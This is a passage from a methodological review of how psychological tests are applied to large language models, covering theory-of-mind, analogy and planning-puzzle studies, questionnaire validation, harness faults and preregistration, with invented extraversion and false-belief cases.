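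Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found one failure and one success that both turned out to be misleading. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, models from 2022 and 2023, stories about faux pas. In one typical story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, and the test asks whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false-belief tests but did badly on the faux pas test, because it tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information.

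GPT-4's reply is defensible, since the story never states what the visitor knew. Strachan and colleagues suspected that the model drew the right inference but wouldn't commit to it. When they asked instead whether she more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. So GPT-4 failed only in being reluctant to commit, which might matter in conversation but is different from missing the faux pas.

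Llama 2 had outscored people on the original question. But in every story the right answer was that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always attributed ignorance would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote versions that implied the speaker did know, and Llama 2's advantage turned out to be an illusion, probably due to a bias toward attributing ignorance. Text-davinci-003's high accuracy on grammatical sentences was misleading in the same way, and in both cases including items with the opposite right answer exposed the problem.

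### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that language models matched or surpassed average human performance on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, [A B C] changes to [A B E], and the model has to change [M N O] in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is [M N Q].

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reasoned that someone who grasps the analogy should also be able to solve it in a reordered alphabet. If the alphabet begins b, q, e, x, a, m, t, k, r and [b q e] changes to [b q a], then [a m t] should change to [a m r]. People still did well with reordered alphabets, but the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-4, dropped sharply. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy.

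Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new problems require counting. A model has seen the ordinary alphabet in order many times, but in the new one it has to work out, for example, which letter comes two places after "t", and language models of that period counted unreliably. To test this explanation, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it solved them about as well as people did.

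Millière and Rathkopf agree with this reply. They accept that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but think this takes people little effort, especially when they can look back at the alphabet. A demand that one kind of respondent meets easily can severely impair another's performance.

However, writing code may help the model with the analogy itself as well as with counting, because it makes the model set out the problem in explicit steps. A narrower test would be to ask the model, without any analogy, which letter comes two places after "t" in the new alphabet. If it failed only on the analogies whose letters it couldn't count to, Webb and colleagues' explanation would be much better supported. Whatever the cause, GPT-4 and its predecessors, working without tools, scored lower with the new alphabet, which limits what one could expect of them with unfamiliar material.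 The drop is weaker evidence that they couldn't identify the relation between the strings.

### The Tower of Hanoi and unsolvable river crossings

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. If the models reasoned in a general way, they should have coped with larger versions of a puzzle they could already solve, but the accuracy of these models fell to zero beyond a certain size.

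The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to list every move.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* soon appeared in reply. Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as first author, later explained that he had written it as a joke, and it contained mistakes. Two of its objections still deserved an answer. One was that the longest solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need some 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. The reply also described a small test in which models did well at writing a short program to generate the moves for 15 disks.

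Output limits can't explain every failure on the Tower of Hanoi. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens at ten tokens per move, which is well within the models' limits. The Apple researchers also reported that giving the models the solution procedure in the prompt did not help much. Asking a model to write a program that solves the puzzle tests a different ability, because the recursive solution is in many textbooks and a model can reproduce it without tracking the disks.

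The scoring rule contains another auxiliary assumption, because it fails the whole solution if one move is wrong. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 completes 255 moves without error 77 per cent of the time, and 1,023 moves, the number for ten disks, 36 per cent. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though its skill at each move hadn't changed. Whether that counts as a failure of planning depends on whether the construct includes carrying out a long procedure without slips.

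The other objection was decisive for the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Even a perfect planner would fail these versions, so the failures are not evidence about planning.

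Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, the models easily solved cases with more than 100 pairs, so the earlier failures came from the unsolvable cases in the test. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work in stages, which makes the output limit less of a constraint. Output length alone therefore does not explain the Tower of Hanoi failures. This result describes models from the first half of 2025, and a researcher can test a newer model on eight disks in an afternoon.

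## Studies that check questionnaires for reliability and validity

The disputes about grammar and the Tower of Hanoi mostly concerned one suspect assumption at a time. A researcher who gives a questionnaire to language models needs many assumptions to be true at once, and psychologists check such sets of assumptions with a *validation study*. They give the questionnaire to many respondents, vary it, compare it with other measures, and see whether the scores follow the pattern they would expect if the questionnaire measured its construct.

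| Check | Expected result | Assumptions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate forms | Reworded items get about the same answers. | The wordings are interchangeable, and the respondent reacts to their meaning. |
| Reversed options | The answers stay the same. | Position in the list has no influence. |
| Convergent validity | Scores on related questionnaires correlate as theory predicts. | The items measure the intended constructs, and the constructs are related in these respondents as they are in people. |
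| Ecological validity | High scorers also behave accordingly on ordinary tasks. | The ratings carry over to situations outside the questionnaire. |

The first two checks concern the instrument, Meehl's $A_i$. The last two also depend on theories about the constructs, his $A_t$, so a failure has more possible causes. A pass can also mislead, since two questionnaires given in the same harness may agree only because of faults in the harness.

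### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran all four checks on 17 models, from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a sexism inventory with 22 statements such as "Women are too easily offended", an eight-item scale of prejudice against Black Americans, and a 30-item questionnaire on moral values. Each model answered one item at a time, at its default temperature, in five runs. The researchers read 100 outputs per model and found that their rule for extracting answers was right at least 98 per cent of the time, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the results.

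They had GPT-5 reword every item and edited the results by hand. In a second variant they reversed the options, with each number keeping its label. In a third they changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Averaging their figures over the 17 models gives these percentages of unchanged answers:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 57 | 62 | 63 |
| Options reversed | 65 | 62 | 58 |
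| Colon replaced by question mark | 92 | 89 | 88 |

Rewording the items and reversing the options changed about equally many answers, but Jung and colleagues call the first result acceptable and the second poor because they used different standards. For the rewording, 144 people in the United States answered both versions, and a model passed unless its inconsistency would have made it an outlier among them. That rule is lenient, although the people took both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers, which would make the rule stricter. For the reversed options, the researchers had no human comparison group. They expected nearly 100 per cent agreement between the two versions because earlier studies had found that option order makes little difference to people.

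That expectation is too high for a program that samples its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67 per cent of its morality answers when a colon became a question mark and 62 per cent when the options were reversed, so much of its inconsistency would probably appear between two runs of an identical prompt. Sampling can't explain the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept 98 per cent of its sexism answers after the punctuation change but 19 per cent after the reversal, about what random choice among six options would give. The smallest Gemma model kept all its racism answers after the punctuation change and none after the reversal, as it would if it chose options by their position. Varying only the punctuation would have made the racism scale look perfectly reliable for that model.

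The scales correlated as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), respect for authority went with higher "benevolent" sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness went with lower hostile sexism (−0.37). But with 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.48 to reach the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and none of these does. The correlation between sexism and racism also has a simpler explanation, since a model that has learned to reject offensive statements will score low on both scales, whatever its attitudes.

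For the check against behavior, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Across 16 models, the questionnaire scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behavior, and the correlation was negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its letters scored highest for gender stereotypes.

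The behavioral tests have harnesses too, and the one for the letters has an apparent fault. It counts words from five lists and calculates how much more often stereotypically female words appear in letters about women, and male words in letters about men. A score of 1 means no difference. The published list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be typical of letters about women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Take two 300-word letters that are identical except for the pronouns, each with ten other communal words, four uses of "him" or "her" as an object, and eleven of "his" or "her" as a possessive. The woman's letter has 25 communal words and the man's has 14, so the ratio of the odds is

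$$\frac{25/275}{14/286} \approx 1.86$$

If the other four lists show no difference, the average is 1.17, which looks like mild sexism. The models' scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so pronouns alone probably don't explain them, but how often a model uses pronouns could affect its rank.

The racism test involves no word counts, so this fault can't explain its result. The test compared the social and economic standing of the neighborhoods recommended to Black and white users. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no difference, perhaps because it couldn't tell good neighborhoods from poor ones. If so, the test partly measures knowledge of American cities.

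### Personality scores from 1,250 prompts

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion. The revised paper covers 18 models, including GPT-4o. Serapio-García and colleagues had each model play many respondents, whereas Jung and colleagues treated each model as one. Combining 50 short biographies with five introductory phrases and five ways of asking for a rating gave 1,250 profiles. For each profile, the model answered a 300-item personality questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related constructs.

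One of their measures of reliability was *Cronbach's alpha*, which shows how far the items on a scale rise and fall together across respondents:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. Suppose four profiles rate one extraversion item 1, 2, 4 and 5, and rate another 2, 1, 5 and 4. Each item has a variance of 2.5, and the totals of 3, 3, 9 and 9 have a variance of 9, so alpha is $2 \times (1 - 5/9) \approx 0.89$. If the two items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would be 5 and alpha would be 0. If all the profiles gave the same answers, alpha could not be calculated.

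This kind of reliability needs respondents who differ, and the differences here came mainly from the biographies. One character is "usually very shy" and another parties in the Atlanta clubs. A high alpha means the model responds to such details consistently across the items, but it doesn't show how extraverted the model is without a biography.

The results depended heavily on training. For Flan-PaLM 62B, which was trained to follow instructions, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Scores for the same trait on the two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, but at about zero in the Llama 2 base models.

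Serapio-García and colleagues also checked *discriminant validity*. A score for extraversion on one questionnaire should correlate more strongly with extraversion on the other than with the other four traits. They wanted an average gap of at least 0.40 between these correlations, and five of the 18 models reached it. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, matching traits correlated at 0.84, but the gap was only 0.28, so non-matching traits still correlated at about 0.56. Something besides the separate traits was affecting the ratings, perhaps a tendency to rate pleasant characters favorably on everything, or a response habit that the prompt produced on both questionnaires.

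Much of the harness stayed the same throughout. The researchers scored the probabilities of the options instead of written answers, presented every item alone, and always listed the scale from low to high. The introductory phrases, such as "Considering the statement" and "Thinking about the statement", are near-synonyms. Because the researchers never reversed the options, their results don't contradict the finding that doing so changes many answers. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), suitably limits its claim to say that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations".

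To compare scores with behavior, the researchers told four models to show a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and write social media posts. Software then rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in a study of people. But the models wrote the posts and answered the questionnaire under the same instruction, and the characters covered a far wider range than an ordinary group of people, which raises a correlation. The experiment is good evidence that these models can play a described character consistently in two formats.

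### A questionnaire about online shopping

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also reported favorable results, for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all released before 2025. They used a 13-item questionnaire asking whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful, whether they are easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. The researchers found that changing the temperature or the random seed barely changed the models' answers, so they began each of 500 runs with a random question and a random answer to it, then let the model answer the rest with its earlier answers in view.

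Alpha was between 0.79 and 0.96 for every scale in three of the models, but as low as 0.41 for one scale in Llama 2. However, the differences between runs began with a number the researchers picked at random. A model that stayed close to its earlier answers would also produce a high alpha, and Sandhan and colleagues had seen some models copy their conversation history in this way. Copying can't fully explain the results, because answers about usefulness agreed more with one another than with answers about ease of use. The models evidently distinguished between the two groups of questions. This is relevant evidence of a capacity such as "psychological reasoning", which is what Li and colleagues call the construct, but not of an attitude toward Amazon.

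The study used one wording of each item and one scale from 1 to 7, so it did not test whether wording or option order matters. Its comparison with 248 people was also easy to pass, because it required only that usefulness and ease of use both predict the intention to buy. Both did, but ease of use was the much stronger predictor in people (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness was stronger in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o).

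### Whether instability counts against a trait

A model may give a wrong answer under one prompt and the right answer under another. If the construct is a capacity, such as tracking beliefs or recognising a faux pas, success in one fair setting supports the claim that the model has it, as long as guessing and shortcuts are unlikely. Failures in other settings may be due to task demands.

*Personality testing of large language models* cites a definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic". On that definition, a model that is extraverted should score as extraverted with any prompt template, because a change of template is about as trivial as a change of situation can be. But ChatGPT scored 4.57 for extraversion with one of Gupta and colleagues' templates and 2.47 with another. The higher score is no reason to discount the lower one, since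 neither is a success in the way a correct answer would be.

In Meehl's formula, the difference lies in what $T$ contains. In a false-belief test, "the letters A and B work as labels" is an assumption about the instrument, and $T$ implies nothing about how the model reacts to letters. A trait theory, however, implies that the model's tendency will stay the same when the letters change. A defender of the theory who blames the letters for a low extraversion score is therefore conceding that something irrelevant controls the answers, which contradicts what the theory implies.

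Traits allow some variation in behavior. People talk less at funerals than at parties, but the most talkative guest at a party is probably also one of the more talkative people at a funeral. The differences between respondents have to persist. Suppose models X and Y score 4 and 3 on extraversion when the answer options are labeled with letters. If they score 3 and 2 when the options are numbered, both scores have dropped by a point and X is still more extraverted. If they score 2.5 and 3.5, the claim that X is more extraverted than Y holds only for lettered options.

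Ratings can be unstable even if the underlying disposition is stable. A shy woman who fills in a questionnaire in a language she barely reads may give erratic ratings and still be shy. Models could well have dispositions that questionnaires miss. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *AI Psychometrics*, assume that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from their training text, and that these traits may influence what they write elsewhere. Jung and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire might miss such traits because a blunt statement about women can trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't, and because a fixed list of options is unlike ordinary use.

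The reply is logically sound and, as with the harness in the false-belief example, it helps more if the questionnaire was already doubtful. But a defender who distrusts the questionnaire that much can't rely on its favorable scores either, so she needs other evidence for the trait.

### Telling a bad questionnaire from a missing disposition

One way to check a questionnaire is to give it to respondents whose disposition is known. If it fails to detect a disposition that the researcher has induced, the questionnaire is at fault. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Stable Personas*, testing seven models in December 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They told the models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no character. Each model rated itself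 on a 12-item scale and described a workday. Three language models then rated the description without seeing the instruction. Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their ratings agreed closely with the three models' ratings.

| Character | Self-rating (0–36) | Observers' rating (0–36) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |

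Questionnaire scores differed across the three characters, and the observers ranked the characters in the same order, so the models can use the scale when they have a clear character to report on. With no character, their ratings resembled those of a moderately affected person, while their workdays looked almost free of symptoms. Given the results with characters, this mismatch is less likely to mean that the questionnaire works badly for language models in general than that the models had no such disposition to report and gave middling answers anyway. However, the test was easy because the instructions described the symptoms outright, and a scale that detects a strong, prescribed disposition may miss a faint one.

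The same study shows how a summary figure can hide instability. The choice among three equivalent ways of describing the characters explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores. But the characters' scores ranged from about 1 to 29, so nearly any other source of variation would look small. The moderate character rated itself 21.1 when the prompt described the symptoms in words and 15.1 when it gave them as numbers. A stable score can also mislead. Over an 18-turn conversation, the highly affected character's self-ratings rose by 0.2, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5.

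A comparison with behavior can also reveal what kind of fault a questionnaire has. In classical test theory, random error weakens a correlation according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5 measured exactly the disposition behind a behavioral test with a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation would be $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Random error can push a true correlation toward zero, but it doesn't turn a positive one negative, except by chance in a small sample. The negative correlations for sexism and racism therefore suggest that the questionnaires measured something else systematically, such as training to reject offensive statements. Better extraction rules or more runs wouldn't repair that.

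Tosato and colleagues found that questionnaires adapted to language models were about as unstable as the human ones, so rewriting the items did not solve the problem. It is still possible that the disposition exists but no questionnaire measures it. To support this, a researcher has to find the disposition in the model's behavior and test that behavior under the same irrelevant changes as the ratings.

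The neighborhood recommendations may reflect a real disposition that the racism scale fails to measure. The gap between the neighborhoods suggested to white and to Black users averaged 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and it varied by only about 0.1 between runs. But every run used the same sentence to make the request, changing only the city, the list of neighborhoods and whether the user wanted to rent or buy. A researcher would next need to reword the request and reorder the list to see whether the models with the largest gaps keep them. The researcher would also need a second task, such as testing for racial stereotypes in creative writing, which Jung and colleagues mention. If the same models stand out in both tasks under every wording, the disposition is real and the scale misses it. If the gaps shrink when the wording changes, or the same models don't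 stand out in the stories, the claim that the models have such a trait is doubtful, however good the questionnaire is.

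## When a failure should count against the construct

After a disappointing score, a researcher has to decide whether to doubt the construct or the harness. No rule settles this, but several checks can limit how much her preferences influence the decision. Two invented cases show what each check adds and where it falls short.

In the extraversion case, the theory is that a chatbot is stably extraverted. The chatbot takes the Big Five Inventory with options running from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) and scores 3.9. When the order is reversed, so that 1 means "agree strongly", it scores 2.3.

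In the false-belief case, the theory is that a chatbot can track false beliefs. The chatbot reads 20 stories like the one about Anna's keys, each ending with "Where will Anna look for her keys?" and two lettered options, and gets 3 right. When the researcher changes the question to "Where will Anna go first to get her keys?", the chatbot gets 19 right.

### Checking the harness on items with known answers

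A researcher can use the harness to give the model items that it must get right if everything works. If the model gets them wrong, the original failure is not yet evidence about the construct.

The two extraversion scores add up to 6.2, close to the 6 she would expect if her script had failed to convert the reversed ratings. To check, she writes 40 plain statements, such as "A week has seven days", and asks the chatbot how far it agrees with each, in both layouts. A script with that fault would record strong disagreement with the statement about the week in the layout with reversed ratings. If it instead records sensible ratings for 39 statements in one layout and 38 in the other, then the script converts the ratings correctly and the chatbot can read the labels.

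After the false-belief stories, the researcher asks where the keys are now and where Anna left them. The chatbot answers all 40 questions correctly, so it can follow the stories and answer by letter, and the script can read its answers.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) includes a check like this in an experiment on mathematics problems. A model saw four earlier attempts at a problem before answering, and it might have combined useful parts of wrong attempts. To test whether the experiment could detect this, Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each in a different wrong attempt. The model solved 77 per cent of them when it saw the attempts and none when it didn't, a difference far larger than the 30-point margin set beforehand. The experiment could therefore detect this simple kind of combining, though Farmanfarmaian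 adds that it might miss others.

The same limit applies to the chatbot. It reads the labels when it rates a fact, but it might not when it rates itself.

### Testing the blamed assumption separately

A defender of the trait could argue that the chatbot may treat options further down the list as meaning "more", and that only an obvious fact overrides the habit. To test this, the researcher needs items that require judgement but don't concern the chatbot. She describes Maria, who phones three friends a day and hates eating alone, and has the chatbot rate Maria on the eight extraversion items. If Maria scores 4.4 in one layout and 4.3 in the other, the chatbot uses the scale properly for other people. The layout then matters only when the chatbot rates itself, as one would expect if it had no settled answer.

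In the false-belief case, the chatbot may have failed because of the phrase "look for", taking the question to mean "Where would Anna have to look to find her keys?" The researcher tests the phrase in a story that involves no beliefs. A delivery robot follows a stored map, and someone moves the parcel after the map was made. If the chatbot names the new place when asked where the robot will "look for" the parcel, but the old place when asked where it will "go first", the phrase causes the error even in a story without beliefs. A critic could still object that an outdated map is so similar to a false belief that the two stories test nearly the same capacity.

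Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a standard of this kind for studies that describe AI systems as anxious, addicted or helpless. Their *alternatives criterion* requires researchers to rule out each rival explanation of a result with a separate indicator. They take the idea from clinical neuropsychology, where a low memory score can come from impairment, poor concentration, refusal or deliberate underperformance. For questionnaires, one rival explanation is that the score reflects how the model handles the answer format. Researchers can rule this out by permuting the options and reporting how often the model refused in each condition.

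Schulz and Scheuber applied the criterion to 43 published studies. One language model coded the studies, and another coded them again independently. No study met the criterion in full. Fifteen met it in part, 14 had excluded no rival explanation, and 13 had data that favored a rival explanation. The criterion did not apply to the remaining study.

A score that indicates something about people may not indicate the same thing about models. A person who scores far below chance on a two-option memory test probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. The chatbot's 3 out of 20 is also far below chance, since a guesser would score that low about once in 780 attempts. But a model that always named the keys' present location would score 0 without tracking anyone's beliefs.

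Separate tests also clear only the assumptions that somebody has thought to blame.

### Running many harnesses and reporting all the results

Running a set of defensible harnesses can reveal dependencies that nobody suspected. For the extraversion case, the researcher combines two option orders, three kinds of option symbol and four instructions, which makes 24 harnesses. Averaged over the instructions, the scores are:

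| Option symbols | Disagreement listed first | Agreement listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Letters | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Words only | 3.3 | 2.8 |

All 12 scores are above the midpoint when disagreement comes first, and all 12 are below it when agreement does, so the overall average of 3.1 is weak evidence that the chatbot is moderately extraverted. A simple preference for one position can't explain the gap with digits, because the gap is 1.6 points and choosing the same position for every item changes this scale score by at most one point.

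For the false-belief case, three colleagues who haven't seen the results write ten versions of the question. The chatbot gets 17 to 20 stories right with eight of them, but 3 and 4 with the two that contain "look for". Reporting only the best version would overstate how robust the success is, and reporting only the average would hide that the failures share a phrase.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much researchers' choices affect the results of *silicon samples*, in which language models simulate human survey respondents. Such studies have an advantage over trait tests because their results can be checked against real people's answers. Cummins simulated 85 people with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and way of presenting the items. The people's belief in a just world correlated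 at 0.26 with their racial preferences. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5 and one fixed set of other choices, it was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

A sample of 85 is small, so some of the disagreement with the human data is noise. When Cummins repeatedly split the people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, nearly as much as simulated correlations differed from human ones (0.26). A second study, with 500 respondents and 66 configurations, gives stronger evidence. It repeated part of a highly cited 2023 study in which the simulated pattern of associations between survey answers had correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. In the 53 configurations with enough usable output, that correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who ran only one configuration could have concluded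 that the method works well or that it barely works.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives an example with *anchoring*, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. On an index where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, models scored from below 0 to above 1 across 2,430 specifications. The harness doesn't account for all of that spread, because the specifications include nine models and five questions, which may really differ in how much anchoring they produce.

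Many harnesses can also share one fault. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe two automatic searches for a better prompt for Qwen3-14B. Each made 975 proposals, and none scored above zero. The starting harness had reasoning switched on and a limit of 64 tokens, so the model never reached an answer, and the searches could change only the prompt's wording. The failures are therefore not evidence about what the model knew.

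Someone also has to decide which harnesses are defensible, because a researcher who wants the extraversion score to look high can include ten layouts that list disagreement first and two that list agreement first.

### Fixing the harness and the scoring rule in advance

A researcher who sees the scores before choosing the harness can pick the one that suits her, even without meaning to. Psychologists reduced this risk in experiments on people through *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro proposes a version for experiments with AI systems, in which researchers would register the model version, the full text of the prompts, the decoding settings and the rule for refused or unreadable answers. They would also disclose how many prompts they tried while developing the experiment.

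Xu and Chen followed their own procedure instead of Vaccaro's template. They fixed their rules before running the models on the questions reserved for evaluation, and scored every unreadable answer as wrong. They also defined in advance how they would explain a gain in accuracy from one harness to another:

$$\Delta = \Delta_V + \Delta_B + \Delta_L$$

$\Delta_V$ is the gain from questions where only the new harness produced a readable answer. $\Delta_B$ is the change on questions that were readable in both, and $\Delta_L$ is the loss from questions that were readable only in the old one. In one comparison, they switched reasoning off and raised the length limit from 512 to 1,500 tokens. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems rose by

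$$0.197 - 0.036 - 0.053 = 0.108$$

The model's accuracy fell slightly on questions whose answers were readable both times, so the whole gain came from answers that the old harness had failed to capture. The preregistered standard counted newly readable answers as the main source of a gain if they supplied over 80 per cent of the contribution from all readable answers. They met that standard in 7 of 12 combinations of model and test.

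In the extraversion case, before running the 24 harnesses, the researcher should write down how many scores must fall on the same side of the midpoint for the trait claim to hold, say at least 22. Only 12 do, so the claim fails by her own standard. In the false-belief case, she sets a pass mark of 18 out of 20 on new stories and decides that a reply naming both places counts as wrong.

Registering a bad scoring rule doesn't make it a good one. In the second of Xu and Chen's four studies, a stricter rule would have changed one of 13 main verdicts. Researchers can also fail to carry out their plans. In Xu and Chen's fourth study, they didn't record digital fingerprints of the prompts before the first evaluation run, so they reported all its results as descriptive only. And registration doesn't stop researchers from trying several versions first and registering the one that worked best. Vaccaro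 argues that disclosing the development history and raw outputs makes deception riskier, though not impossible.

### Requiring each repair to predict something new

Meehl held that a repair must yield new predictions, and repeating the repaired test on more of the same items hardly counts as testing a new prediction. Xu and Chen began their research because of such a repair. An automatic search had improved the score of a small model trained on the biology of aging by adding a "rescue", in which the harness asked the question again with reasoning turned off whenever a reply had used nearly all its tokens. The improvement held up on a second set of questions.

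Later audits found that the starting harness had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions, and that a version with reasoning off throughout was not meaningfully worse than the rescue and used less than half as many tokens. The audits also found that the script had been sending the model each question's correct answer, presented as one of the model's own earlier replies. Every run contained this fault, so repeating the test couldn't expose it. Xu and Chen then put known faults into working harnesses, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, rerunning the test in the same faulty harness reproduced the distortion as if it were a real result.

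In the extraversion case, a defender might say that the chatbot is extraverted but digits and letters confuse it. If so, it should score about 3.9 in both orders when the options are only words. It scores 3.3 and 2.8, so this defense fails.

In the false-belief case, the researcher explains the failure by supposing that the phrase "look for" misled the chatbot. If so, the chatbot should do well when it isn't asked a question. The researcher gives it new stories that stop as Anna comes home, and asks for the next sentence. In 18 of 20, the chatbot has Anna open the drawer, where she left her keys. This is better evidence than another score of 19 out of 20 on the reworded question, because the wording of a question can't explain the result.

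How new a prediction has to be is a matter of judgement. A story with different names and a cupboard instead of a drawer is technically new, but a chatbot that passed the original would probably pass this one for the same reason, whether that reason is the ability being tested or something else.

### Applying the same scrutiny to successes

The reworded question contains the word "first", which might lead a chatbot to name the first place in the story. To rule this out, the researcher adds 20 stories in which Anna watches Ben move the keys, so the right answer is the second place. A chatbot that always named the first place would get none right, and this one gets 18. Strachan and colleagues also used items with the opposite answer to show that Llama 2's success on faux pas stories was only apparent.

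In the extraversion case, the score of 3.9 deserves as much suspicion as the 2.3. If the researcher had expected an extraverted chatbot and used only the usual layout, she might never have reversed the options. Human-like scores are especially easy to get. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that average human scores on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. A model that repeats one option throughout can land near those averages. They argue that similar scores barely support the trait claim, because researchers could have interpreted a dissimilar score as a different personality instead of a refutation.

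Capacity tests can also produce empty successes. One of Xu and Chen's prompt searches raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions about aging from 20 to 54 per cent, the same score it would have got by always giving the single most successful answer. The new prompt had made the model's answers resemble a constant guess. On the questions about whether a person would survive, it answered "Yes" 95 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent before.

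The choice of scoring rule can also create an apparent success. Farmanfarmaian compared a model that had read several earlier solutions with one that had seen only their final answers. When at least two of the solutions were correct, reading them in full gave an apparent advantage of 16.1 points if the program scored the first answer in each response. But the model could have been quoting that answer from an earlier solution. When the program scored the final answer instead, the advantage fell to 0.8 points.

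The hardest explanation to rule out is that a model is continuing familiar text. To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *forecast*, in which models from other developers predict an experiment's result from its materials. In one published study, GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three forecasting models, asked how a person would score, predicted both changes and their approximate size. The study therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of text about anxious people. Schulz and Scheuber add that a correct forecast doesn't show the state is absent, since a model that had it would answer the same way.

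With these invented results, the extraversion flip counts against the claim that the chatbot has a stable extraversion that the questionnaire can measure, while the false-belief failure counts only against a phrase in the test's wording. If Maria's rating had flipped along with the chatbot's own, the researcher could have blamed the layout. If the chatbot had named the drawer even when Anna saw the keys move, its 19 out of 20 would have been very weak evidence that it can track false beliefs.

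### What to do when the score depends on the harness

Some researchers would not count a failure against the construct until the harness has been ruled out as the cause. Millière and Rathkopf's warning against auxiliary oversight supports this approach, and Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, note that a system may understand language even if it fails an imitation game, a test that people sometimes fail too. The approach is sound for capacities but not for extraversion, which has no right answer that a different layout could bring out. Even for capacities, researchers can postpone the judgment indefinitely unless someone specifies beforehand which checks would rule out the harness.

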